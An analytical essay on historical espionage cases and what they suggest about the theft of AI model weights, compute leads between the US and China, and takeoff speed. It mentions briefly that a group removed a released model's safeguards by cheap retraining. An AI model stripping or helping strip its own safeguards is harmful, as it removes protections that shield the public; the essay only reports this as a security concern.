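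Eastern Bloc engineers had IBM's manuals but not its manufacturing skill. They had to reproduce the System/360's behavior with their own circuits, and they had particular trouble making reliable disk drives. The first Ryad computers went into production around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, announced in 1970. Its Eastern equivalents appeared in the late 1970s, so the lag had hardly changed.

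A copier that waits for each new product before starting, and takes *c* years to copy it, will always be at least *c* years behind. It can narrow the gap only by copying faster or by adding work of its own. The Soviet Union had capable designers, among them Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was a fast scientific computer of the late 1960s. Lebedev opposed copying IBM, and critics have since blamed the decision to copy for leaving Soviet computing permanently behind.

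The decision to copy IBM only partly explains why Soviet computing lagged. The Soviet Union was already behind when it made that decision in 1969, and the poor components and quality control that delayed the resulting Ryad machines would also have held back native designs. Copying gave Soviet users thousands of compatible computers and far more software than they would otherwise have had. It probably raised the general standard of Soviet computing while making it nearly impossible to overtake IBM.

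### What stealing did for East German industry

Economists could use East German records to estimate how espionage affected a whole economy. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information it received from informants in the West. Between 1968 and 1989 it logged 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants. Half of them delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington, codenamed Froebel, delivered 5,344.

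Stasi staff had labeled each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries to count how much stolen information each industry received each year. More than 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more over three years in industries that had received more stolen information in the previous three. They used total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. They controlled for patent applications, the initial productivity gap, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected all industries in the same years.

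This comparison could mislead if the Stasi chose its targets according to how it expected each industry to develop. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the flow of information predicted from informants already active in 1970. They then repeated it using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Those departures probably had more to do with retirement or a job change than with Stasi strategy. Both methods gave larger effects than the main analysis. The researchers also looked for an effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no clear sign of one.

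The final version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), concludes that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to a summary by the American think tank ITIF (2022). The 2017 version put the overall effect at about 6 percent, so the figure evidently depends on details of the method. Even with espionage, East Germany stayed far behind. In the 2017 version, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Without espionage, an East-to-West ratio 13.3 percent lower would have made that about 3.3 times.

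Electronics was the Stasi's main target, yet West Germany's productivity lead in the sector grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the lead would have reached 562 percent. Stealing kept East Germany from falling much further behind, but it could not close the gap because the technology advanced faster than East Germany could absorb it.

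Most of the benefit came from a small number of stolen items. Of the items the Stasi rated for quality, only 2.8 percent were "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Stolen information also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because engineers there could make use of it. The Soviet physicists who built the bomb could also make use of the information they received.

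East German industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents of their own. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considers the whole program a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs. For example, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip in November 1986, and an informant delivered the technology in September 1988. By then, Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never made more than small numbers of them.

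Glitz and Meyersson disagree with Macrakis and call the program a success, because the gain in productivity exceeded the loss from doing less research. But they had no reliable figures for what the spying cost, and patents are only a rough measure of research. Their results do support Macrakis's claim that a country that comes to depend on stolen research tends to do less of its own.

### The Navy's keys

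John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union keys for the Navy's cipher machines, which it could use without building anything. He and three people he recruited supplied the keys from late 1967 until the FBI arrested him in 1985. The Navy had designed the machines on Kerckhoffs's principle, so that they would protect its messages even if an enemy captured one. In January 1968 North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* with several of them on board. The captured machines would not have been enough to read the Navy's messages without the keys that Walker was selling.

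Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said the Soviets had read more than a million messages. He returned to Moscow three months later, so his figure deserves some caution. Walker delivered the keys in batches, often months apart, so many of the messages must have been old by the time the Soviets decrypted them.

The Soviets learned from Walker's ring how easily the Americans could track Soviet submarines, but making the submarines quieter took longer. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the ring also helped the Soviets learn how the Americans made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Information alone was not enough, so in the early 1980s the Soviets bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western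 export controls.

For seventeen years the Navy made plans that depended on secrecy it did not have. In peacetime the United States suffered little visible harm, and nothing exposed the mistake. In a war, Soviet commanders might have known where American ships were and what their orders were, and much of the Navy's superiority could have disappeared within days. Because no war came, nobody knows how bad the damage would have been. The arrests allowed the Navy to change its keys and procedures and make new messages secret again.

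### Stealth fighters and tacit knowledge

The theft of American fighter designs was much larger than any by Cold War spies. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research treats the theft of F-35 data as a success for China. He says the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, and the hackers reached it through less secure companies among its many contractors. China then built what he calls a copycat.

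Gilli and Gilli accept that the theft was vast but argue that it helped China much less than people assume. They compare China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, with the American F-22. China could draw on stolen designs, a crashed American F-117 stealth aircraft, engineers hired from Western companies and a great deal of Russian help. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and in 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* battleship within three to five years, with much less access to British technology.

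Their explanation is that weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. To use foreign designs, a country needs advanced laboratories, test facilities and factories, which economists call its absorptive capacity. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer with thirty years in a factory may recognize that one version of a part will be easier to make than another without being able to say why.

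Such machines are sensitive to small errors. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface spoiled the F-117's stealth. Mauro Gilli told *The Diplomat* (Gady, 2019) that stolen designs may be out of date, lack technical details or contain instructions that an outsider can't understand. No single recruit can fill these gaps either, since Lockheed needed fifty engineers to design the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

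Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States tried to make more of a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that remaking the material took ten years and cost more than $90 million. This is good evidence that documents are not enough, although poor record-keeping was partly to blame, and the Chinese hackers had many more records to work from.

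Engines gave China the most trouble. It spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and in 2018 its engineers still couldn't explain why the engine intended for the J-20 kept failing. Gilli and Gilli also argue that copying saved China little money. They estimate the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they give, $100 to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

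China has since made a lot of progress. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 “Fat-Neck” Closes Gap with F-35* reports that an upgraded J-20 has flown with the long-delayed engine. According to 19FortyFive's *1,000 Stealth Fighters by 2030*, China had more than 300 J-20s in early 2026 and was building 100 to 120 a year, while the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s in total. The Chinese air force now also flies a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, according to the defense publisher Janes.

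Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply, not that it would fail, and that has held up fairly well. But people who complained about the theft were also right that it helped China. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) cites the analyst Matt McInnis, who thinks that espionage and Russian know-how together cut China's lag from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. That is an expert's guess, and it doesn't separate what China stole from what it bought. Even so, halving the lag is a large gain, especially for a country that can then build in large numbers.

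### Selling faults to a known thief

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began passing documents to French intelligence, which codenamed him Farewell. The nearly 4,000 documents described how the Soviet Union stole Western technology, and included lists of what Soviet industry wanted and the names of more than 200 officers assigned to get it. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss of the National Security Council staff proposed using the lists to supply the Soviets with goods that would pass inspection and fail later.

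In *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article for the CIA's journal, Weiss wrote that the CIA carried out the plan. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines went into a gas pipeline, and flawed plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Western governments then expelled many of the officers Vetrov had named.

The best-known part of the story is the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who had worked with Weiss, claimed in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No Soviet record or independent witness has confirmed it. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region at the time, said the only explosion he knew of that year was a smaller one caused by bad construction. A KGB veteran has reasons to deny an American success, but Reed's memoir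 is not enough evidence for the claim. Weiss's broader account is more credible, though it too comes from a participant, and nobody has published a measurement of the damage.

The evidence for Vetrov's documents, and for the expulsions that followed, is much firmer. They show that a victim who knows what a thief wants can choose what the thief finds. The Americans could do this only because the KGB didn't know about Vetrov. A rival that could see everything would also see which goods were faulty, or how a model's outputs had been altered to mislead copiers.

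### The cases compared

| Case | What leaked | What did not | How long copying took | Who kept the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Implosion design, plant plans, measurements | Uranium in quantity, production plants | 4 years, perhaps 6 or 7 without spies | The United States lost its monopoly but kept a larger stockpile until the late 1970s |
| IBM System/360 | Manuals, software, sample machines | Manufacturing skill | About 8 years, and about 7 for the next generation | IBM |
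| East German industry | 189,725 items, mostly on electronics | The ability to absorb most of them | Varied; too slow in electronics to keep up | West Germany, by a smaller margin |
| US Navy ciphers | Keys and manuals | Ships, crews, precision machine tools | None needed for the keys | Unclear, because no war tested it |
| Stealth fighters | Designs, a crashed aircraft | Engine-making and other tacit knowledge | 12 years between the F-22 and the J-20 | The United States, by a shrinking margin |
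| Farewell | Western goods, some of them doctored | The fact that the West had the shopping list | Not known | The West, by its own account |

These cases came to light, usually because somebody confessed, defected or opened an archive. Undiscovered thefts may have gone better for the thief. None of these programs leaked everything, so the full-visibility assumption describes something worse than any of them experienced.

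### Is a stolen model a blueprint or a working copy?

Stealing a model's weights differs from stealing blueprints because the weights are the finished product. The obstacles that Gilli and Gilli describe mostly arise in production, which a stolen model has already gone through. The thief can benefit from the tacit knowledge its makers used in training without acquiring that knowledge.

Aircraft software is also information, but it is useless without the aircraft it controls. A language model runs on general-purpose AI chips that many companies own. Running a large one requires software to spread it over many chips, which engineers at any serious AI company know how to write. Getting a stolen model to work should take days or weeks, compared with four years for the bomb and eight for the System/360. The closest precedents are Walker's keys and IBM's software, which ran on Ryad machines as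 soon as those machines existed.

Retraining a stolen model to remove its safeguards is cheap too. Ladish says his group spent a few hundred dollars doing this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released.

Training the next model is more like building the next engine. It takes data, large numbers of chips, and people who can tell when a training run is going wrong or which experiment to try next. Researchers often call this last ability "taste", and stolen files contain little of it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 guide for doctoral students that they acquire it partly by watching how an adviser reacts to their ideas.

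Tacit knowledge is unlikely to protect an AI project as well as it protected the makers of jet engines. AI researchers do most of their work in code, configuration files and written messages, so a rival that could read all of it would have a far more complete record than the Soviets got from Fuchs and Hall. The rival could often test a puzzling detail with a small experiment, whereas someone copying a jet engine might have to cast a new turbine blade. A stolen model trained on internal documents might even supply some of the know-how, which Lockheed's drawings could not.

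China's leading AI companies are also much closer to the frontier than its aircraft industry was in the 1990s. In East Germany, stolen information helped most in the industries that were least far behind, and the Soviet bomb project could use what its spies sent because it had excellent physicists. The bomb is therefore a better guide than the J-20 to how quickly a strong AI company could use a stolen method. The J-20 is more relevant to the machines used to make AI chips. China has spent more than a decade trying to copy the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, citing a Reuters report from December 2025, describes a prototype in Shenzhen that engineers had assembled partly from salvaged ASML parts.

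A shortage of hardware can hold back a rival that has all the plans. But Groves counted on such a shortage when he guessed that the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb, and they needed four. A project's leaders should be suspicious of any estimate that depends on what a rival can't buy, mine, smuggle or build.

Faster copying also leaves the copier less far behind. Always being eight years behind IBM was a serious handicap for the Soviet Union. A state that could steal each new AI model within weeks would be only weeks behind, as long as it had enough chips to run what it stole. But it would depend on continued theft. If it had let its own research decline, as East German industries seem to have done, and the leader then secured its model weights, the copier would start falling further behind with the first model it failed to steal.

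## Can a lead in computing power last if everything else is shared?

A lead in chips can last for years, because nobody can copy a chip over a network. The lead in capability they provide is much shorter. If a rival sees all of a project's methods, having five times as many chips puts the project only about seven months ahead. If the rival can also steal each finished model, its lag on those models shrinks to the time the theft takes. The leader's lasting advantage is that it can run several times as many copies of the same model.

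Chips have to be manufactured, and each one that a smuggler diverts is one that somebody else doesn't get. Stealing a chip's design doesn't give a rival the means to make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, relies on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML has managed to manufacture, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. TSMC's Chinese competitor SMIC gets fewer working chips out of its process, and they perform worse. AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

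China also can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1 percent by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### What chips buy after a theft

Suppose a rival has a project's weights, code and results, but a fifth as many chips. It can run the same model, though only a fifth as many copies at once. Since each copy can write software or do research, the project has five AI workers for every one of the rival's.

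This advantage could be even larger between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and argues that this matters more than its research lead of a few months. If China put half its compute into research, one American company could match that amount, and the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China, or (9 − 0.5)/0.5. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the figure would be 15, which hardly weakens the argument.

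Raw compute may understate the advantage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from newer chips, so a rival with older ones probably has a smaller share of the world's agent capacity than of its compute.

More chips also allow more experiments, but research speed rises by a smaller factor than the number of chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With the same researchers, five times as much compute would roughly double the speed. Parrack similarly estimates that an American company with 3.5 times a Chinese competitor's compute might do research 1.9 times as fast.

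Under the full-visibility assumption, the leader doesn't keep this advantage for itself. It pays for the experiments, and the rival reads the results.

The leader can also use its chips to train a larger next model. That model should be better than anything the rival can train with the same methods, but it stays exclusive only until somebody steals the weights.

### How long the lead lasts

A simple formula illustrates how quickly a rival with fewer chips would catch up if it had the same methods, though the result is not a forecast.

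Suppose the leader has *r* times the rival's compute. Both sides' compute grows *g*-fold a year, and the methods they share improve efficiency *a*-fold a year. Each side's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of *g* · *a* a year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, when (*g* · *a*)^*L* = *r*. Taking logarithms gives the lead:

*L* = ln *r* / ln(*g* · *a*)

A reasonable value for *g* is 2.5. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For *a*, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, researchers make estimates of this kind by placing many models on one scale of capability, then working out statistically how much of the improvement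 came from extra training compute and how much from better software.

Multiplying the two figures gives fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the same rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures imply. If *r* is 5, the lead is ln 5 / ln 15, or about 0.59 years (about seven months).

Secrecy lengthens the lead. If the project keeps its newest methods to itself for *s* years, its advantage in effective compute becomes *r* · *a*^*s*. Half a year of secrecy then has the same effect as about 2.4 times as much compute, and raises the lead from 7 months to 11. If methods stopped improving, the rival could catch up only by adding chips, which would take 21 months.

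| Leader's compute advantage | Lead if all methods are shared | Lead with half a year of secrecy | Lead if methods stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 11 months | 21 months |
| 9 times | 10 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 11 times | 11 months | 15 months | 31 months |

If all methods are shared, doubling the leader's chips adds only about three months to its lead, however many chips it already has. A two-year lead would take 225 times the rival's compute.

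How long a lead in computing power lasts depends heavily on how fast the rival grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A rival growing that fast would close a fivefold gap in about 14 months if the leader's computing power stayed the same.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for stricter export controls, says that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. According to the formula, an elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 11 months if every method leaks. If the controls froze China's compute completely, the lead would start at 16 months and lengthen as America added chips. A complete freeze is unrealistic, so the upper end of Anthropic's range probably depends on secrecy too. Anthropic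 competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

The formula assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their next model. A rival that sees everything can put in a larger share, because it can skip many of the experiments. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), experiments account for most of AI companies' spending on compute. Suppose the leader uses 60 percent of its compute for experiments and the rival uses none. A fivefold advantage in chips then becomes a twofold advantage in compute for the next model, and the lead falls from seven months to three. A rival that did this for long would probably become worse at research, as seems to have happened in East Germany, but it could do very well for a few generations of models.

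The formula has two other omissions that favor the leader. One is the time a training run takes. Epoch AI points out that even if a rival learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version. Adding three months of exclusive use to the formula extends the lead by about two months.

Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each token. In the example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If the gain grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in scale, a leader with five times its rival's compute would get only about 20 percent more efficiency from the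 design.

A rival that steals finished models avoids all these delays. If it gets the weights a month after training ends and spends two weeks setting them up, it is six weeks behind, no matter how few chips it has. It would fall the full seven months behind only if the thefts stopped.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute range from about sixfold to tenfold. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of total compute capacity and China 12 percent. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the lead at tenfold and growing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

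National totals don't measure one project's lead. American chips are spread over several leading companies, so Parrack compares individual laboratories and puts the American lead at about 3.5 to one. If China pooled its chips in a single project and the United States did not, the gap would narrow further. The gap between some other companies is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

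TIME, citing Epoch AI, reports that Chinese language models have lagged behind American ones in capability by seven months on average. Epoch's *Data Insights* finds that the best model with published weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, although private investors had put $285.9 billion into American AI in a year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. It is hard to know how much time a 2.7 percent lead represents, because a small difference in test scores can take a few weeks or a year to close, depending on the test.

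An average gap of seven months is within the range the formula gives for compute ratios of 3.5 to 9. This only weakly supports the formula, because Chinese companies don't see everything and have also caught up through distillation.

These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about data that Anthropic published in December, gives the pretraining loss of three such models. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, while an internal model from November reached 0.225. An American company's real lead may therefore be longer than its products suggest, unless its Chinese rivals are also holding models back. Under the full-visibility assumption, the rival has the internal models too,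 so that extra lead disappears.

### Which ways of catching up work

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up by using that compute more efficiently. A technique can close the gap only if it helps that company more than the leader, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both double their efficiency.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent better methods fast enough. A shortage of chips does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has come up with some notable ideas, but testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of compute. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

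Rivals can copy methods quickly. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer companies also copy, by reading academic papers and studying open models, so ordinary leaks don't favor poorer companies by much.

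With full visibility, the rival would see everything the leader did, while the leader would still learn only what the rival published. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies don't yet have this view of their American competitors. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be an odd use of scarce chips if they already had the leading American companies' results.

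Distillation favors the poorer company more clearly than any other technique, because it requires a better model to learn from. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens.

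Small copies score much lower, though. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Companies still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to make a model reason well on a wide range of tasks.

Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation were equivalent to tripling a rival's compute, the lead in the formula would fall from ten months to about five. Epoch notes that leading companies could respond by keeping their best models to themselves. That works against distillation, but a project that expects its weights to leak can't rely on it.

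### Do methods matter more than chips?

Aschenbrenner thinks that American algorithmic secrets could be worth more than ten times as many chips. In the formula, a tenfold advantage in effective compute is worth ten months. To gain that advantage from secrets alone, the project would have to keep its methods about 15 months ahead if methods improve sixfold a year, or two years ahead at the slower rate Aschenbrenner assumes. Other companies followed o1 quickly enough to suggest that many secrets don't last that long. Under the full-visibility assumption they have already leaked, so Aschenbrenner's claim is a good reason to improve security but doesn't help a project whose security has failed.

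Anthropic's data raise a harder problem. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to a similar publication by OpenAI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan holds that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

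Better methods can also improve a model without a better base model. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. The gains came from later training. A rival with a decent base model and the stolen training recipe could hope for similar gains.

If China knows how to train a model with 10^26 operations, a shortage of chips won't stop it. At ordinary efficiency, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about four months, and Chinese companies own the equivalent of roughly a million H100s.

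Plan A, a proposed international agreement to slow AI development, would make new methods public, on the theory that governments could monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) argues that if a frontier model takes so little compute, some unmonitored groups of chips may already be large enough, or soon will be.

Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would let a company match it with about 10^26. This is reassuring about how much computing power the newest models require, but it also suggests that the requirement may not stay that high for long.

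Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a company also needs it to run experiments and generate training data. Tadepalli likewise says that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without enough chips to test them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that compute remains essential, but expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

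For a project with good security, this is a strong answer, because more chips produce more secrets. It is much weaker if the secrets leak, since the rival gets the results of the experiments without needing the chips to run them. Faster progress in methods also shortens the lead that a given advantage in chips provides. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of sixfold, the example project's lead would fall from seven months to six, though it could still run five times as many copies.

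### Smuggled and rented chips

The American government tries to preserve its advantage by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some chips get through. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people for diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost roughly $50,000, that would be about 50,000 chips. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two months. But they would amount to about 0.3 percent of the chips in the largest American clouds. Smuggling on this scale could give a rival a strong model, but it would do little to help the rival run as many copies as the leader can.

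Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. As of May 2026, American export law covered sales of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that it is equivalent to between 670,000 and 9 million H100s. According to the same analysis, which uses data from Epoch AI, the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million sold since 2022. If Chinese companies own 5 percent of the total, they have about 1 million of their own. At the low estimate for rentals, the American advantage is still about nine to one. At the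 high estimate, Chinese companies would have more compute than those American clouds had left for everyone else. The high estimate is an upper bound and probably far above the real figure, but even 3 million rented chips would cut the advantage to about three to one and the formula's lead to five months.

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). It is too early to know how well the rule will work. An owner can hide its customers behind a chain of resellers, as the sellers of access to Claude have done, but the rule at least addresses a large uncertainty in the compute ratio.

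Rented chips are less useful to a state that steals AI technology than chips it owns. The company renting them out can cut off access, and the state would take a considerable risk by loading stolen American weights onto machines an American company controls. Training its own models on rented chips with stolen methods would be safer, because the training code would be harder to recognize than stolen weights.

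Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term. If China gets more chips, it may be able to power them more easily than the United States. According to TIME, China has produced more energy than America since 2010. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage. General Groves's misplaced confidence that the Soviets lacked uranium is a good reason to take that criticism seriously.

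### Does an unsecured project have a lead?

The consultancy Gladstone AI argues that a project without adequate security has no real lead, because rivals can take whatever it makes. Parrack partly agrees, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can obtain most of it overnight through distillation or theft. Gladstone is right about model quality, since spending more on training mostly improves the model that the rival will steal.

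Parrack argues that even if China had the same models, America could deploy about nine times as much AI. That advantage is most valuable for work that can be split into many separate tasks, such as writing software for a whole economy or running thousands of different experiments. It is less valuable when one success is enough, because if a stolen model can work out how to build a new weapon, a rival needs only enough copies to do it once.

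A leader can also use part of its computing advantage to protect the rest. Parrack suggests that an American company could match Chinese research with a fraction of its compute and use the remainder for safety and security. But extra compute can't provide every kind of security. It might help a company find flaws in its software, for example, but the company would still have to vet employees and build guarded data centers.

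### Publishing the weights on purpose

Some companies choose to make their models visible. After DeepSeek released the weights of R1, several other Chinese companies released theirs. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek's example when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. This visibility is only partial, because a company that publishes its weights can still keep its training data, failed experiments and next model secret.

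A follower loses less by publishing its models than the leader would. A model that trails the frontier by half a year contains little that the strongest companies need, and giving it away attracts users and developers. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, though Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's users are not typical. But China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*.

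A company that gives away its model needs another advantage. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as a bet that widespread adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more than having the most advanced models. A rival that copies the software in a factory robot still has to build the robots and the factory. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, China's models are slightly worse than America's, but China gains ground by adopting them faster and selling cheap AI services abroad.

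This strategy still requires chips. RAND argues that China's shortage of compute makes it harder to deploy AI widely, experiment with different approaches and sell AI services to other countries. Smaller models and manufacturing skill can partly compensate for the shortage, but a country still needs enough compute to run AI throughout its economy.

Chinese companies may also be losing interest in openness. Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best models private, and Epoch AI sees Alibaba moving the same way. Meta, the American company that had argued most prominently for open models, has wavered too. Companies publish models most readily when they have little to lose, so if Chinese companies reach the frontier, they may become as protective of their weights as the American companies are now.

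## How does takeoff speed change what a lead is worth?

A lead of a few months is worth little if AI keeps improving at its ordinary pace. It could be worth a great deal once AI does most of the research that improves AI, because each month would then bring much more progress. But if rivals can read every new method immediately, faster research also shortens the lead. The leader's advantage then depends on how long rivals take to copy a method and what the leader can do in the meantime.

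### Three speeds

Early writing on takeoff speed described two extremes. In a fast takeoff, one project's AI improves itself so quickly that everyone else's systems stop mattering. In a slow one, AI transforms the economy over several years, and many groups have similar systems throughout. Tom Davidson's model falls between them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, it predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. Such progress is gradual but still very fast.

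Three speeds of progress matter for planning. In steady progress, people direct the research and the supply of chips limits its pace. In acceleration, AI does a growing share of the research, and methods improve several times faster than people alone could improve them. In a very fast takeoff, AI does nearly all the research and makes years of progress in weeks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, passes through all three in under two years. It tracks a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that a company makes in one week. The leading company's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September. Total progress speeds up less, because about half of it ordinarily comes from adding chips, and automating research doesn't make chips arrive faster.

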